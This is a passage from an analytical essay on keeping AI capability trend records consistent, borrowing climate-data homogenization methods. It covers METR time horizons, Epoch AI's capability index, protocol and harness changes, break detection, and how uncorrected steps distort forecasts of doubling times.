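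An offset can't remove this difference in slope. If a chart joined the old points, raised by the offset, to the new ones, the doubling time would appear to fall from 4.0 months to 3.6 when the suite changed, even if progress had been steady. The offset also misplaces models outside the anchors' range.

| Reading on the old suite | Converted with the offset | Converted with the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
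| 4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 49 min |
| 16 hours | 22 hours | 28 hours |

The two methods nearly agree in the middle of the anchors' range, so checking the offset on a typical anchor would not reveal the problem. The first and last rows are extrapolations with either method, because no anchor has a horizon that short or that long.

METR's real suites show a similar stretch. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven models measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If that slope held for all models, a doubling time of 4.0 months on the old version would become 3.3 months on the new one. The interval only just excludes 1, and its two ends would give 3.9 and 2.9 months.

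Seven models give such a wide interval because the precision of a slope depends on the spread of the anchors as well as their number. If the readings scatter around the line by 0.3 doublings, the four anchors in the example give the slope a standard error of 0.3/√5, or 0.13, which is too large to tell 1.105 from 1. Four anchors spaced evenly from 4 minutes to 16 hours would give a standard error of 0.05. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* therefore recommends anchor panels that testers design in advance, with models from several developers and from the whole range of earlier scores. The usable range is limited, though, because a model that fails every task on a harder suite gives almost no information about the conversion.

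That audit also includes allowing for uncertainty in both sets of readings. Ordinary least squares treats the old readings as exact. Random error in them makes the fitted line too flat, so the true stretch may be somewhat larger than the fitted one.

The same audit also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more demanding reasoning, so it doesn't meet the conditions for equating. A conversion between the two can predict one score from the other for models like those six, but the scores measure different things.

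### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI has to link dozens of benchmarks that nobody designed to match. Its model, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, predicts the score of an AI model on a benchmark as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the AI model's capability (its ECI), *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the benchmark's slope. This is the Rasch formula with a slope for each benchmark, and with a benchmark's overall score in place of a single answer. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 show what the slope does.

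| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| At ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| At ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, distinguishes sharply between models whose ability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, distinguishes less sharply between models over a wider range of ability.

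Few models have taken all 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI doesn't fill in the missing scores. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores that exist, much as climatologists solve for all the corrections in a network of weather stations at once. A model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI and another that scored 59% on WeirdML would both get an estimated capability of 150 from those scores alone, even if neither had taken the other's test. Epoch AI requires more evidence than one score, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end shows only that the test was far too hard or far too easy. For models that qualify, it uses the extreme scores too.

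Leaving gaps is safe if the missing scores would have been similar to the others, but developers tend to publish their good results. The index treats an unpublished result the same as a test that nobody ran, so selective publication can raise a model's ECI. In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff also said that they test leading models first, so coverage of smaller models is patchier.

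The fit gives each benchmark its own amount of noise, which shrinks as the expected score nears 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 points around an expected 50%, they vary by 6 points around an expected 90%. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise in the index can't come from an assumption that progress is steady.

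Epoch AI still has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. During the fit, it makes the benchmarks' difficulties add up to zero and their slopes multiply to 1. It then shifts and stretches the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

When Epoch AI adds benchmarks, it refits everything and plans to keep the two anchors at the same values. Other models' scores can change as a result. Suppose the fit estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.4, GPT-5 at 1.9 and a newer model at 2.5. The newer model's ECI is 130 + 20 × (2.5 − 0.4)/(1.9 − 0.4) = 158. If new benchmarks lower GPT-5's estimate to 1.6 and leave the others unchanged, the newer model's ECI becomes 165, although its own estimate is still 2.5. Combining ECI values from fits made on different dates could therefore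 create a break in a trend line.

Shifting and stretching the whole scale changes how many points models gain per year, but not the ratio between two years' rates. This matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which depends on whether progress has doubled in speed. The ratio does depend on the logistic curve, though. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different curve that fitted the scores about as well could stretch the upper part of the scale more than the lower part, which could change the size of an acceleration.

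The index covers a long period by linking shorter comparisons in a chain. A benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 is too easy for the models of late 2026, so comparing GPT-4 with those models requires benchmarks and models from the years between. Errors build up along the chain. If each of four links has an independent error of 2 points, the total error is typically 4 points. If all four errors are in the same direction, as contamination might cause, the total is 8. Ho accepts this weakness in school tests and aims for meaningful comparisons within any period of four to eight years. He mentions the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted. Whether or not it was still the original ship, it was very similar to the ship of a few years before.

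The same kind of model can handle revisions of a benchmark. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does this for the Artificial Analysis index, which was revised so often that models rose and fell on it even when they hadn't changed. It treats an updated benchmark as a new test if more than half of the models scored both before and after the update have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. Models with scores from several periods then act as the anchors. GPT-4o, for example, has 17 scores from 2024 to 2026. The fitted scores match the real ones fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.88 across tests and a minimum of 0.70. Like a climatologist's test for breaks, the rule misses small changes that add up, because a series of revisions that each moved scores by half a point would never count as a change.

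### Predicting time horizons from other benchmarks

Developers have usually published other scores for a new model before METR finishes testing it. In February 2026 one analyst tried to use those scores to predict METR's results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The analyst added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, kept ten benchmarks from the combined set that tested agents or difficult reasoning, and re-estimated each model's ability. To convert ability into the logarithm of the time horizon, the analyst fitted a straight line to eight models that METR had already measured, giving more weight to stronger models.

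The method fitted the older models well, but its prediction for Opus 4.6 was far above the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two models shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3-Codex led by 65% to 63%. Most of Opus's advantage came from a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI, which counted as the hardest benchmark in the set. The analyst didn't trust this result, partly because Anthropic might have published only its best scores, and guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

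Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the analyst added the model, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro rose. Opus had a score on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.3-Codex had one on SWE-Bench Pro, so GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither had any new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

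When few models have taken a benchmark, one new model's scores can shift its estimated difficulty, and with it the ability estimates of the other models. A score of 50% is evidence of an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so if the estimated difficulty drops by 5 points, the same score becomes evidence of an ability 5 points lower. Benchmarks that dozens of models have taken are much less sensitive to a new model. But forecasters care most about the newest models, whose scores tend to come from the newest benchmarks.

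The analyst's guess of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 was about half a doubling below METR's corrected figure of 12 hours, and well inside METR's wide interval. That is reasonable for a rough early estimate, but half a doubling is about two months of progress at the recent pace, so the estimate is too uncertain to fill a gap in the series.

Different tests seem to agree better on the slope of a trend than on its level. A separate calculation of time horizons from WeirdML gave a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, but the horizons themselves were almost four times as long as METR's. A forecaster who spliced the two series without using an overlap to align them would add a false jump of nearly two doublings.

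### One number for many abilities

Putting tests on a single scale means assuming that, apart from noise, a better model is better at everything. Epoch AI found a clear exception in November 2026, when it graded models by hand on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index.

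The slopes in the index give a rough idea of the size of that gap. Going from 65% to 82% takes about 11 ECI points on a benchmark like WeirdML and about 4 on one like ARC-AGI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so the difference on Epoch AI's own tasks might be worth between a fifth and a half of the progress between the two models. The index shows almost none of that difference. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI graded these tasks against the standard it expects of employees rather than counting successes.

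Epoch AI offers separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the software and mathematics versions keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit but re-estimate each model's ability from the relevant benchmarks alone. This shows whether a model is unusually strong in one field, but the estimates are noisier because they use fewer scores per model. Epoch AI also converts ECI values into expected scores on each benchmark. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI, so one that scores 50% is weaker there than expected from its overall ECI.

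Statisticians can also estimate several abilities for each model instead of one. With four abilities, they have to estimate four times as many numbers per model from the same incomplete table of scores, and a forecaster would have four trends and no single measure of the pace of progress.

Ho offers a different defence, arguing that a measure of overall progress doesn't need to describe everyone it covers. The US consumer price index still measures inflation when petrol gets much more expensive and bananas don't, even though people who take the bus and eat bananas experience less of it. Statisticians also replace rotary phones with mobile phones in the index without asking what a rotary phone would cost today. NAEP's mathematics score is a similar average. Among fourth-graders, number skills had risen steadily since 2003, while scores in algebra, geometry and data had pulled the recent average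 down.

This defence works for the ECI as a measure of general progress, but not for choosing between two models for a particular job. It also requires sensible weights. A price index's weights reflect what households buy, whereas the ECI's depend on which benchmarks people have built and how closely each one follows the common trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses whole-benchmark scores, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares the benchmarks' descriptions and gives less weight to those that resemble many others, so ten similar coding tests don't count ten times. But reweighting can't reveal a difference in an ability that none of the benchmarks tests.

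## Which climate methods carry over to AI scores, and which fail?

Climatologists rely most on comparing a station with its neighbours, which share the same weather. The obvious equivalent for a benchmark is to compare it with other benchmarks taken by the same models, since the scores all reflect those models' abilities. A change to one test should therefore stand out against the others.

### Benchmarks as neighbouring stations

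Suppose six models, released one after another, are tested on three benchmarks. Between the third and fourth releases, the makers of benchmark A fix some faulty tasks but keep the name, so their leaderboard still shows a single series.

| Score (%) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 12 | 18 | 27 | 62 | 73 | 82 |
| Benchmark B | 27 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 73 | 82 |
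| Benchmark C | 18 | 27 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 73 |

On test A alone, model 4 looks like a breakthrough. To check, an analyst first converts each score to log-odds, which in the Rasch model equal the AI model's ability minus the test's difficulty. Subtracting one test's log-odds from another's for the same AI model cancels the ability and leaves only the difference in difficulty, which should be the same for every AI model.

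| Difference in log-odds | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A − C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B − C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both differences that involve A jump by 1.0 at model 4, while B − C stays level, so A is the test that changed. A's log-odds rose by 1.5 between models 3 and 4, with 0.5 due to progress and 1.0 due to the repair.

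Correcting real benchmarks takes one more step because some separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. By Epoch AI's slope estimates, a gain of 10 ECI points adds 0.8 to a model's log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI, so the difference between the two log-odds would drift by 1.3 even if neither test changed. Dividing each test's log-odds by its slope removes this drift, but the slopes are estimated from the same scores, and repairing a test may change its slope.

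The method also needs several models with scores on the same tests before and after the change. The climatologists' pairwise algorithm uses a neighbouring station only if it has no break of its own for 24 months on either side. SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark, came out in August 2024. The testing firm Vals AI last updated its results on 1 September 2026 and has since archived the benchmark. Its useful life was thus about two years, half the four years of data that the algorithm needs around a single break.

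Epoch AI's index handles the gaps by fitting all the scores together, but the fit can correct for a new version of a test only if someone enters it as a separate test. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, listing the old and repaired versions separately among the index's 59 current benchmarks. It also rescales the old scores to account for known errors. Since 43% of the old problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, a score of 40% enters the fit as 40/57, or 70%.

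When a model has taken both versions of FrontierMath, the index uses only the newer score. This avoids counting the model's math performance twice, but it also leaves out the most direct evidence of how the versions compare, so the link between them has to come from other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has a single entry, even though it was overhauled in February 2026. If the fit included scores from before and after the overhaul, it would treat both versions as equally difficult, and the index would rate older models slightly too low and newer ones slightly too high.

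The index includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so it is not a fully independent check on METR's series. Hausfather and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared old US weather stations with the reference network, and they reran the corrections without the reference stations. The equivalent here would be to refit the index without METR's results. Including those results probably has little effect on the index for most models, but it could matter for new models with only a few scores.

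### When all the benchmarks drift together

Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of models 4, 5 and 6 on all three benchmarks in the example leaves the differences between benchmarks unchanged. The comparison therefore doesn't detect the shift, and the extra 0.5 looks like progress.

A training method could have this effect on real scores. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a developer gives the model a problem, has a program check the answer, and adjusts the model to make whatever led to accepted answers more likely. Most benchmarks also use a program to check answers, and METR's Thomas Kwa points out that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment. To keep scores from overstating performance on real work, testers therefore have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which Kwa says is hard.

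Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's suite measures exactly the skills developers concentrate on. Most tasks in the length range that mattered for leading models at the time were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, and OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting those skills. The post doesn't accuse developers of trying to raise their place on METR's chart, since they probably have other reasons to train on such work. But that range had only 14 tasks, so each one accounted for about 7 percentage points of the success rate there.

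Adding more automatically graded benchmarks can't expose an error that they all share. A better check is a record that doesn't depend on automatic grading, such as the project maintainers' reviews that METR (2026) collected. However, those reviews gave only weak evidence that the gap between them and test scores was widening.

Companies' own records of their AI use are another possibility. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, differences of 5.0 and 5.4 doublings.

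Real work is messier than a test and may be harder by a fixed amount, and a constant gap of that size would not affect the trend. Ramez Naam's more important finding is that the gap grew, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A drift shared by all the benchmarks would produce this pattern. However, METR's published series was missing data after May, so Naam used horizons converted from ECI scores, and an error in the slope of that conversion would also produce a growing gap. Staff may also have given better models messier work. Four months of data is not enough to separate these explanations.

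### How large must a break be before anyone can find it?

Without a reference series, an analyst can only search the capability series for a jump. In the HOME test, the program that searched single records more than doubled the trend error. Venema and colleagues warn that nobody can distinguish small breaks or gradual changes in a single record from real variability. AI records are even less suited to this search because they are so short.

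Suppose a series has 30 models, evenly spaced along a straight trend, and the protocol changes halfway through. Kwa says that METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation *σ* of each reading is about 0.5 doublings. Fitting a line and a step together gives the step a standard error of

4*σ*/√*n* = 4 × 0.5/√30 ≈ 0.37 doublings.

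In a series with no trend, the 4 would be a 2. A rising line already accounts for much of the difference between the first and second halves of the series, so it is harder to estimate the size of a step.

| Series of 30 models | Smallest significant step (doublings) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line, date of change known | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Trend line, date unknown | about 1.15 | 2.2 |
| Difference from a reference, date known | 0.4 | 1.3 |
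| Difference from a reference, date unknown | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Difference from a reference, date unknown, change three models before the end | 1.0 | 2.0 |

These figures use the 5% significance level, and a step of exactly the size shown would reach it only about half the time. They also assume that the differences from the reference are as noisy as the readings themselves. With a poor reference, the differences would be noisier, and a step would have to be larger to be detected as often.

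METR's statistical correction of March 2026 changed recent models' estimates by up to 0.32 doublings. Detecting a step of that size in the middle of a raw trend would take about 150 models even if its date were known, and METR's series had 33. A search for breaks could detect a change as large as the move from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified, which doubled GPT-4o's score, but a change that large is obvious without a statistical test. Climatologists split a series at each break and test the pieces, which here would leave even fewer models in each test.

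The search can also make a new instrument look like faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for accelerations by fitting a single date at which the trend becomes steeper, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. If only three models have come out since a change, a new harness might raise all three by 0.5 doublings, while an acceleration might raise them by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These patterns differ on only two models, by 0.25 doublings each, which is half the noise in a single reading. An analyst who doesn't know that the harness changed would have little chance of telling them apart.

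### Logs and repeat measurements

Metadata works at least as well for AI as for weather stations. Venema and colleagues expected that the climatologists in the HOME test would have made smaller errors if they had received documentation for some of the breaks. AI testers can document changes as they make them. METR keeps a dated log going back to March 2025 that includes the correction of March 2026. Epoch AI logged an upgrade to a software library on 13 February 2026, the day after its big overhaul. It raised the version number to 2.0.1 although it expected no effect on scores.

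A log of measurement changes helps only if readers use it. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster pace the most relevant news in METR's January 2026 update, with horizons now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR changed its tasks in the same release. A reader who knows this can compare the results for the 14 models that METR measured on both task suites before deciding how much of the faster growth comes from the models rather than the new tasks.

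The logs don't cover changes on the developers' side. A developer can alter a hosted model without changing its name, and nobody records when test answers leak into training data. In the US weather network, correcting only the documented changes added false warming to the daily lows, because the undocumented changes tended to have the opposite effect. Similarly, if AI testers corrected for every new harness but not for leaked answers, the adjusted trend could still be wrong.

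Repeat measurement is easier in AI than in climatology, because anyone with an old model's stored weights can run it in a new harness, whereas nobody can measure the temperatures of 1941 with a modern thermometer. If we run ten models on both versions of a test and the differences between their paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the average shift has a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.1. Searching the raw trend for a step would take about 400 models to reach the same precision.

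An old model also can't have learned the answers to the new tasks, because its training ended before they existed. If it hadn't memorised the old tasks either, comparing its results on the two versions measures the effect of changing the tasks and harness, undistorted by memorised answers. But a newer model may have seen the new tasks, and rerunning an older model can't show how much that helped.

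A withdrawn model is like a closed weather station. Once a developer shuts down a model whose weights it never released, outside testers can't run it again, and its scores stay on the old scale unless someone estimates a conversion. Models with downloadable weights can be rerun indefinitely, which makes them good anchors, but they are usually some months behind the best hosted models. Another complication is that several companies may host the same weights with different settings. METR looks for a stable, correct service from a provider that keeps no data, since most of METR's tasks are secret.

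Testers can correct part of the record if they save each model's answers. When only the grading rule changes, they can regrade those answers, even for a model that no longer exists. Regrading doesn't work after a change of harness, because the model would have acted differently in the new one.

### Where AI records differ from weather records

Other differences between climate records and AI scores limit every method. A weather station measures one place year after year, while each point on an AI chart is a different model. Forecasters often plot only the best score so far, which is like recording each year's temperature from whichever station read highest. With independent errors of 0.5 doublings, the higher score of two equally able models would be about 0.3 doublings too high on average, and the highest of ten about 0.8. An increase from two to ten competing models could therefore add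 half a doubling to a record line without any change in ability or protocol. The effect on METR's series is smaller because its models attempt the same tasks and share many of the errors.

The index has a similar weakness. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting provider. This is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but a model with eight results has more chances of a lucky high score than a model with two.

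Release schedules can also affect the trend line. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) imagines a company that has a far stronger model than anyone else. On a scale that only ranks models, releasing it once would raise the top of the chart by one place, while releasing a hundred models that improve in small steps towards it would look like an extraordinary burst of progress. Epoch AI doesn't calculate its index from ranks, but the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

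Testing also changes what it measures, because AI developers respond to benchmarks, whereas the weather doesn't respond to thermometers. Testers respond to models too. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two. The range of a new suite thus depends on the testers' forecast of progress, even though progress is part of what the trend line should show.

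Weather stations close for many reasons, most of them unrelated to temperature, but benchmarks close because their scores have become too high or too suspect. On Vals AI's final list for SWE-bench Verified, the top three models, from three companies, scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, a spread of about four tasks in 500. If Vals AI used the full set, the leader failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. Some of those passes may reflect leaked answers or close knowledge of the projects' conventions.

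A joint fit can handle missing scores when testers drop a benchmark because of results already in the table, but not when a developer withholds a result because it is poor. Retirement also makes the overlap between old and new benchmarks less useful, because the old scores tend to be least informative while both are in use.

A degree Celsius also means the same at every temperature, but a point on an AI scale isn't guaranteed to. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first put GPT-5 at 2.7 on its index and later at 150, only because it chose a new zero and unit. That does no harm if everyone uses the new series throughout. The assumed S-shaped curve matters more because, Lewis argues, without it the scores can show which model is better but not by how much. Homogenization could then still rank models correctly, but it couldn't establish that progress had doubled in speed.

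Human time avoids some of this arbitrariness, but how well it predicts AI success depends on the kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR also found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks. Time horizons therefore can't serve as a common unit for joining suites from different fields, even though they would all be in hours.

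### Is a better harness an error?

When a town grows around a weather station, the air there warms and the thermometer correctly records it. Whether researchers should remove this warming from the data depends on what they are studying. Climatologists who study global temperature try to remove it, because the town covers very little of the Earth, but a doctor who studies deaths from heat in the town should keep it, because the residents live with those temperatures.

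A better harness poses the same kind of problem. Suppose an old and a new model have each run in both an old and a new harness, with these time horizons.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| New model | 3 hours | 8 hours |

To measure the change in what AI systems can do, researchers should compare 1 hour with 8 hours, a rise of 3 doublings. The harness is part of the system, so removing its effect would understate progress. To measure how much the models improved, they should hold the harness constant, but the answer then depends on which harness they use. The models improved by 1.6 doublings in the old harness and 2.4 in the new one, because the new model makes better use of the new tools, and no statistical method can settle which figure is right.

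Testers choose harnesses differently. CAIS runs every model in the same plain harness, so its series tracks changes in the models. METR first tries each model on a small development set of tasks, picks a suitable harness from options that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Its series therefore tracks what each model can do with a harness that suits it. A better harness that appears in 2027 could show that METR's readings for 2025 models were too low. METR would have to rerun those models to find out, because otherwise the whole gain would appear to come from newer models.

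Whether to hold the harness fixed should depend on what the series is for. Someone worried about what a criminal could do with AI should track systems, since the criminal would use the best harness available. Someone who asks whether larger training runs produce better models should hold the harness fixed. Whether gains from reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks count as drift also depends on the use. They are real progress if the chart is about work that a program can check, and become drift only when readers treat the chart as a measure of all skilled work. The tester should write down what the series is meant to measure before seeing which choice gives the steeper line.

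### A standard for keeping the record

Climatologists' experience suggests that when a protocol changes, AI testers should run a panel of old models on both versions in the same month, as NAEP does with students in its bridge studies. The panel should cover the whole range of ability and include some models with downloadable weights, so that testers can still run part of it after hosted models are withdrawn.

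The tester should then publish the raw scores alongside the adjusted ones, with the reason for each adjustment. Several adjusted versions are better than one, such as one that uses a constant offset, one that uses a fitted line, and one that leaves out the models that have only old readings. A forecaster who gets the same growth rate from all of them can worry less about which adjustment to use.

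A private reference set would serve the same purpose as the US Climate Reference Network. The tester would never publish or revise the tasks in the set, which would range from very easy to far beyond current models, and every new model would attempt them all in the same harness. But outside reviewers can't look for mistakes in tasks they can't see, and reviews of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro found serious errors in large shares of both. A trusted outside group could audit the set before the first run, because later repairs would cause the kind of break the set is meant to detect. Even a well-made set would stop measuring improvement once models solved all of it.

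The adjustment method needs its own blind test. One group could simulate a table of model scores on benchmarks, with a known growth rate, then add harness changes, leaked answers that accumulate over time, and a drift that affects every benchmark. It would also delete scores the way real testers lose them, by retiring tests that have become too easy. Other groups would try to recover the growth rate, which the first group would keep secret until the deadline.

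When comparison with neighbours made temperature data worse in HOME, Venema and colleagues could mostly trace the fault to inexperienced users or to code that was new for the exercise. Much of the code for adjusting AI scores is also new, so similar mistakes are likely. Venema and colleagues also point out that participants in a blind test can't correct mistakes they discover after the results come out. A practice round with published answers would catch many of these mistakes before the real test.

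The repeat runs are fairly cheap on ordinary benchmarks. On Vals AI's list, the leading model cost $1.29 per SWE-bench Verified task, or about $645 for all 500. At that price, running ten models on two versions of the protocol would cost about $12,900. If random variation between runs gives one model's score difference a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the average difference for ten models has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so running each model once on each version is enough for a rough estimate of a constant offset.

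Time horizons take far more time and money to measure. According to METR, one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, so testing a panel of ten one after another would take at least 10 to 20 weeks. The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November are also much longer than the old ones. Kwa calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive".

METR and Epoch AI already follow parts of this standard.

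| Practice | METR's time horizons | Epoch AI's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dated log of changes | Yes | Yes, with version numbers |
| Old models rerun after a change | 14 of 33 models in January 2026 | Key models on SWE-bench Verified, a selection on FrontierMath |
| Old and new versions available | Yes, with raw data and code | Yes for FrontierMath, but the default SWE-bench Verified graph omits old results |
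| Private tasks | 194 of 228, but the suite has changed | Varies by benchmark |

Open data has already let Nguyen and Fithian replace METR's curve, and ErnestScribbler replace its treatment of human times, without running new tests. The closest METR has come to a blind test is checking how well each statistical model predicts results on tasks left out of the fit. That helps to choose between curves, but it can't show whether the growth rate is right, because nobody knows the true rate.

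Epoch AI has a harder job because it runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its index. The other 46 come from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, so their owners can change a test without telling Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists like-for-like testing as one improvement it would like. It does document changes to its own statistics. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical model for the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Anyone with saved values from the old version should download the whole series again before adding new models to it.

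## How far does an uncorrected change distort an extrapolated trend?

A forecaster who fits a straight line to a capability series uses the line's slope and its level at the end. An uncorrected protocol change shifts both, by an amount that depends on the size of the change, when it happened and how long the record is.

### The effect of one step

Suppose developers release models at even intervals over *L* years. After a fraction *f* of that time, a new harness raises every later reading by *d* doublings. Least squares weights each reading by its distance in time from the middle of the record, so the step adds this amount to the slope:

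*d* ∫(*t* − *L*/2) d*t* (from *fL* to *L*) ÷ ∫(*t* − *L*/2)² d*t* (from 0 to *L*) = [*d L*² *f*(1 − *f*)/2] ÷ [*L*³/12] = 6*f*(1 − *f*)*d*/*L*.

The error is largest when the step falls at the midpoint, where it equals 1.5*d*/*L*. This formula assumes a continuous stream of models. For *n* separate models, the exact error is *n*/(*n* + 1) times as large, or 3% smaller for 30 models.

Real releases are concentrated in the later years. For any spacing of release dates, the error is *d f*(1 − *f*)(*t̄*₂ − *t̄*₁)/Var(*t*), where *f* is now the share of models released before the step, *t̄*₁ and *t̄*₂ are the average release dates before and after it, and Var(*t*) is the variance of all the release dates.

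If capability doubles steadily 3 times a year for three years, and a harness change makes readings 1.5 times as large (0.585 doublings) from the midpoint on, the fitted slope rises by 1.5 × 0.585/3 = 0.29, to 3.29 doublings a year. The apparent doubling time falls from 4.0 months to 3.6.

The fitted line is also 0.29 doublings too high in the middle of the record, because half of the readings include the extra 0.585. A forecast for one year past the end is 2.5 years from the middle, so the slope error of 0.29 doublings per year adds another 0.73. The forecast is therefore 1.02 doublings above what the old harness would measure. The new harness reads 0.585 doublings higher than the old one, so on the new scale the forecast is 0.44 doublings too high, or 1.36 times the correct value.

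| Share of the three years before the step | Fitted slope (doublings per year) | Doubling time (months) | Forecast one year ahead, on the new scale (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 3.9 | 0.20 too high |
| 25% | 3.22 | 3.7 | 0.40 too high |
| 50% | 3.29 | 3.6 | 0.44 too high |
| 80% | 3.19 | 3.8 | correct |
| 90% | 3.11 | 3.9 | 0.26 too low |

In the last two rows, the step is recent, so most of the readings are still on the old scale and the fitted line passes below the newest models. The line is also too steep, but it takes a while to catch up with the true trend. With the step at 80%, the two errors cancel exactly one year after the end of the data, and a forecaster who checked the prediction then would find no error.

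Starting the forecast from the newest reading instead of the fitted line removes the error in level and leaves only the 0.29 from the slope. But the forecast then includes all the noise in one model's reading, which has been about 0.5 doublings for METR's series.

If gradual drift from leaked answers adds 0.3 doublings a year throughout a record, the slope is too high by exactly 0.3, however long the record is. Drift therefore distorts long records more than a step does. The 0.585-doubling step adds 0.29 to the slope of a three-year record but only 0.13 to that of a seven-year record. A forecast that extends the drift may still predict future scores correctly, because the drift may continue, but it will overstate what the models can do.

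### A break or an acceleration?

Suppose one series records a real speedup of 1 doubling a year, starting on the same day that another series gets a new harness worth 0.5 doublings. The first series rises above its old trend line by 1 more doubling each year, while the second stays 0.5 doublings above its old trend line if its underlying rate of progress doesn't change.

| Doublings above the old trend | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
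|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faster progress | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Without reruns, only later models can distinguish an acceleration from a break in measurement, because an acceleration keeps widening the gap from the old trend and a break doesn't. If ten models come out each year, each reading has a noise of 0.5 doublings and the old trend is known exactly, the slope among the new models has a standard error of 0.55 after one year and 0.19 after two. An acceleration of 1 doubling a year takes about 13 months to reach two standard errors, and an acceleration half that size takes about 20 months. The wait is somewhat shorter in practice, because models attempt the same tasks and share some of their errors. Rerunning a few old models in the new harness can distinguish the two within weeks.

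The choice of curve also affects the size of the distortion. Suppose an analyst fits one line to the first 18 months of the three-year record and another to the last 18, and the harness changes halfway through the second period. The second slope is then 3 + 1.5 × 0.585/1.5 = 3.59, so steady progress looks like a 1.2-fold acceleration. To avoid this, the analyst needs to fit a curve that allows a jump in level at the date of the change as well as a new slope.

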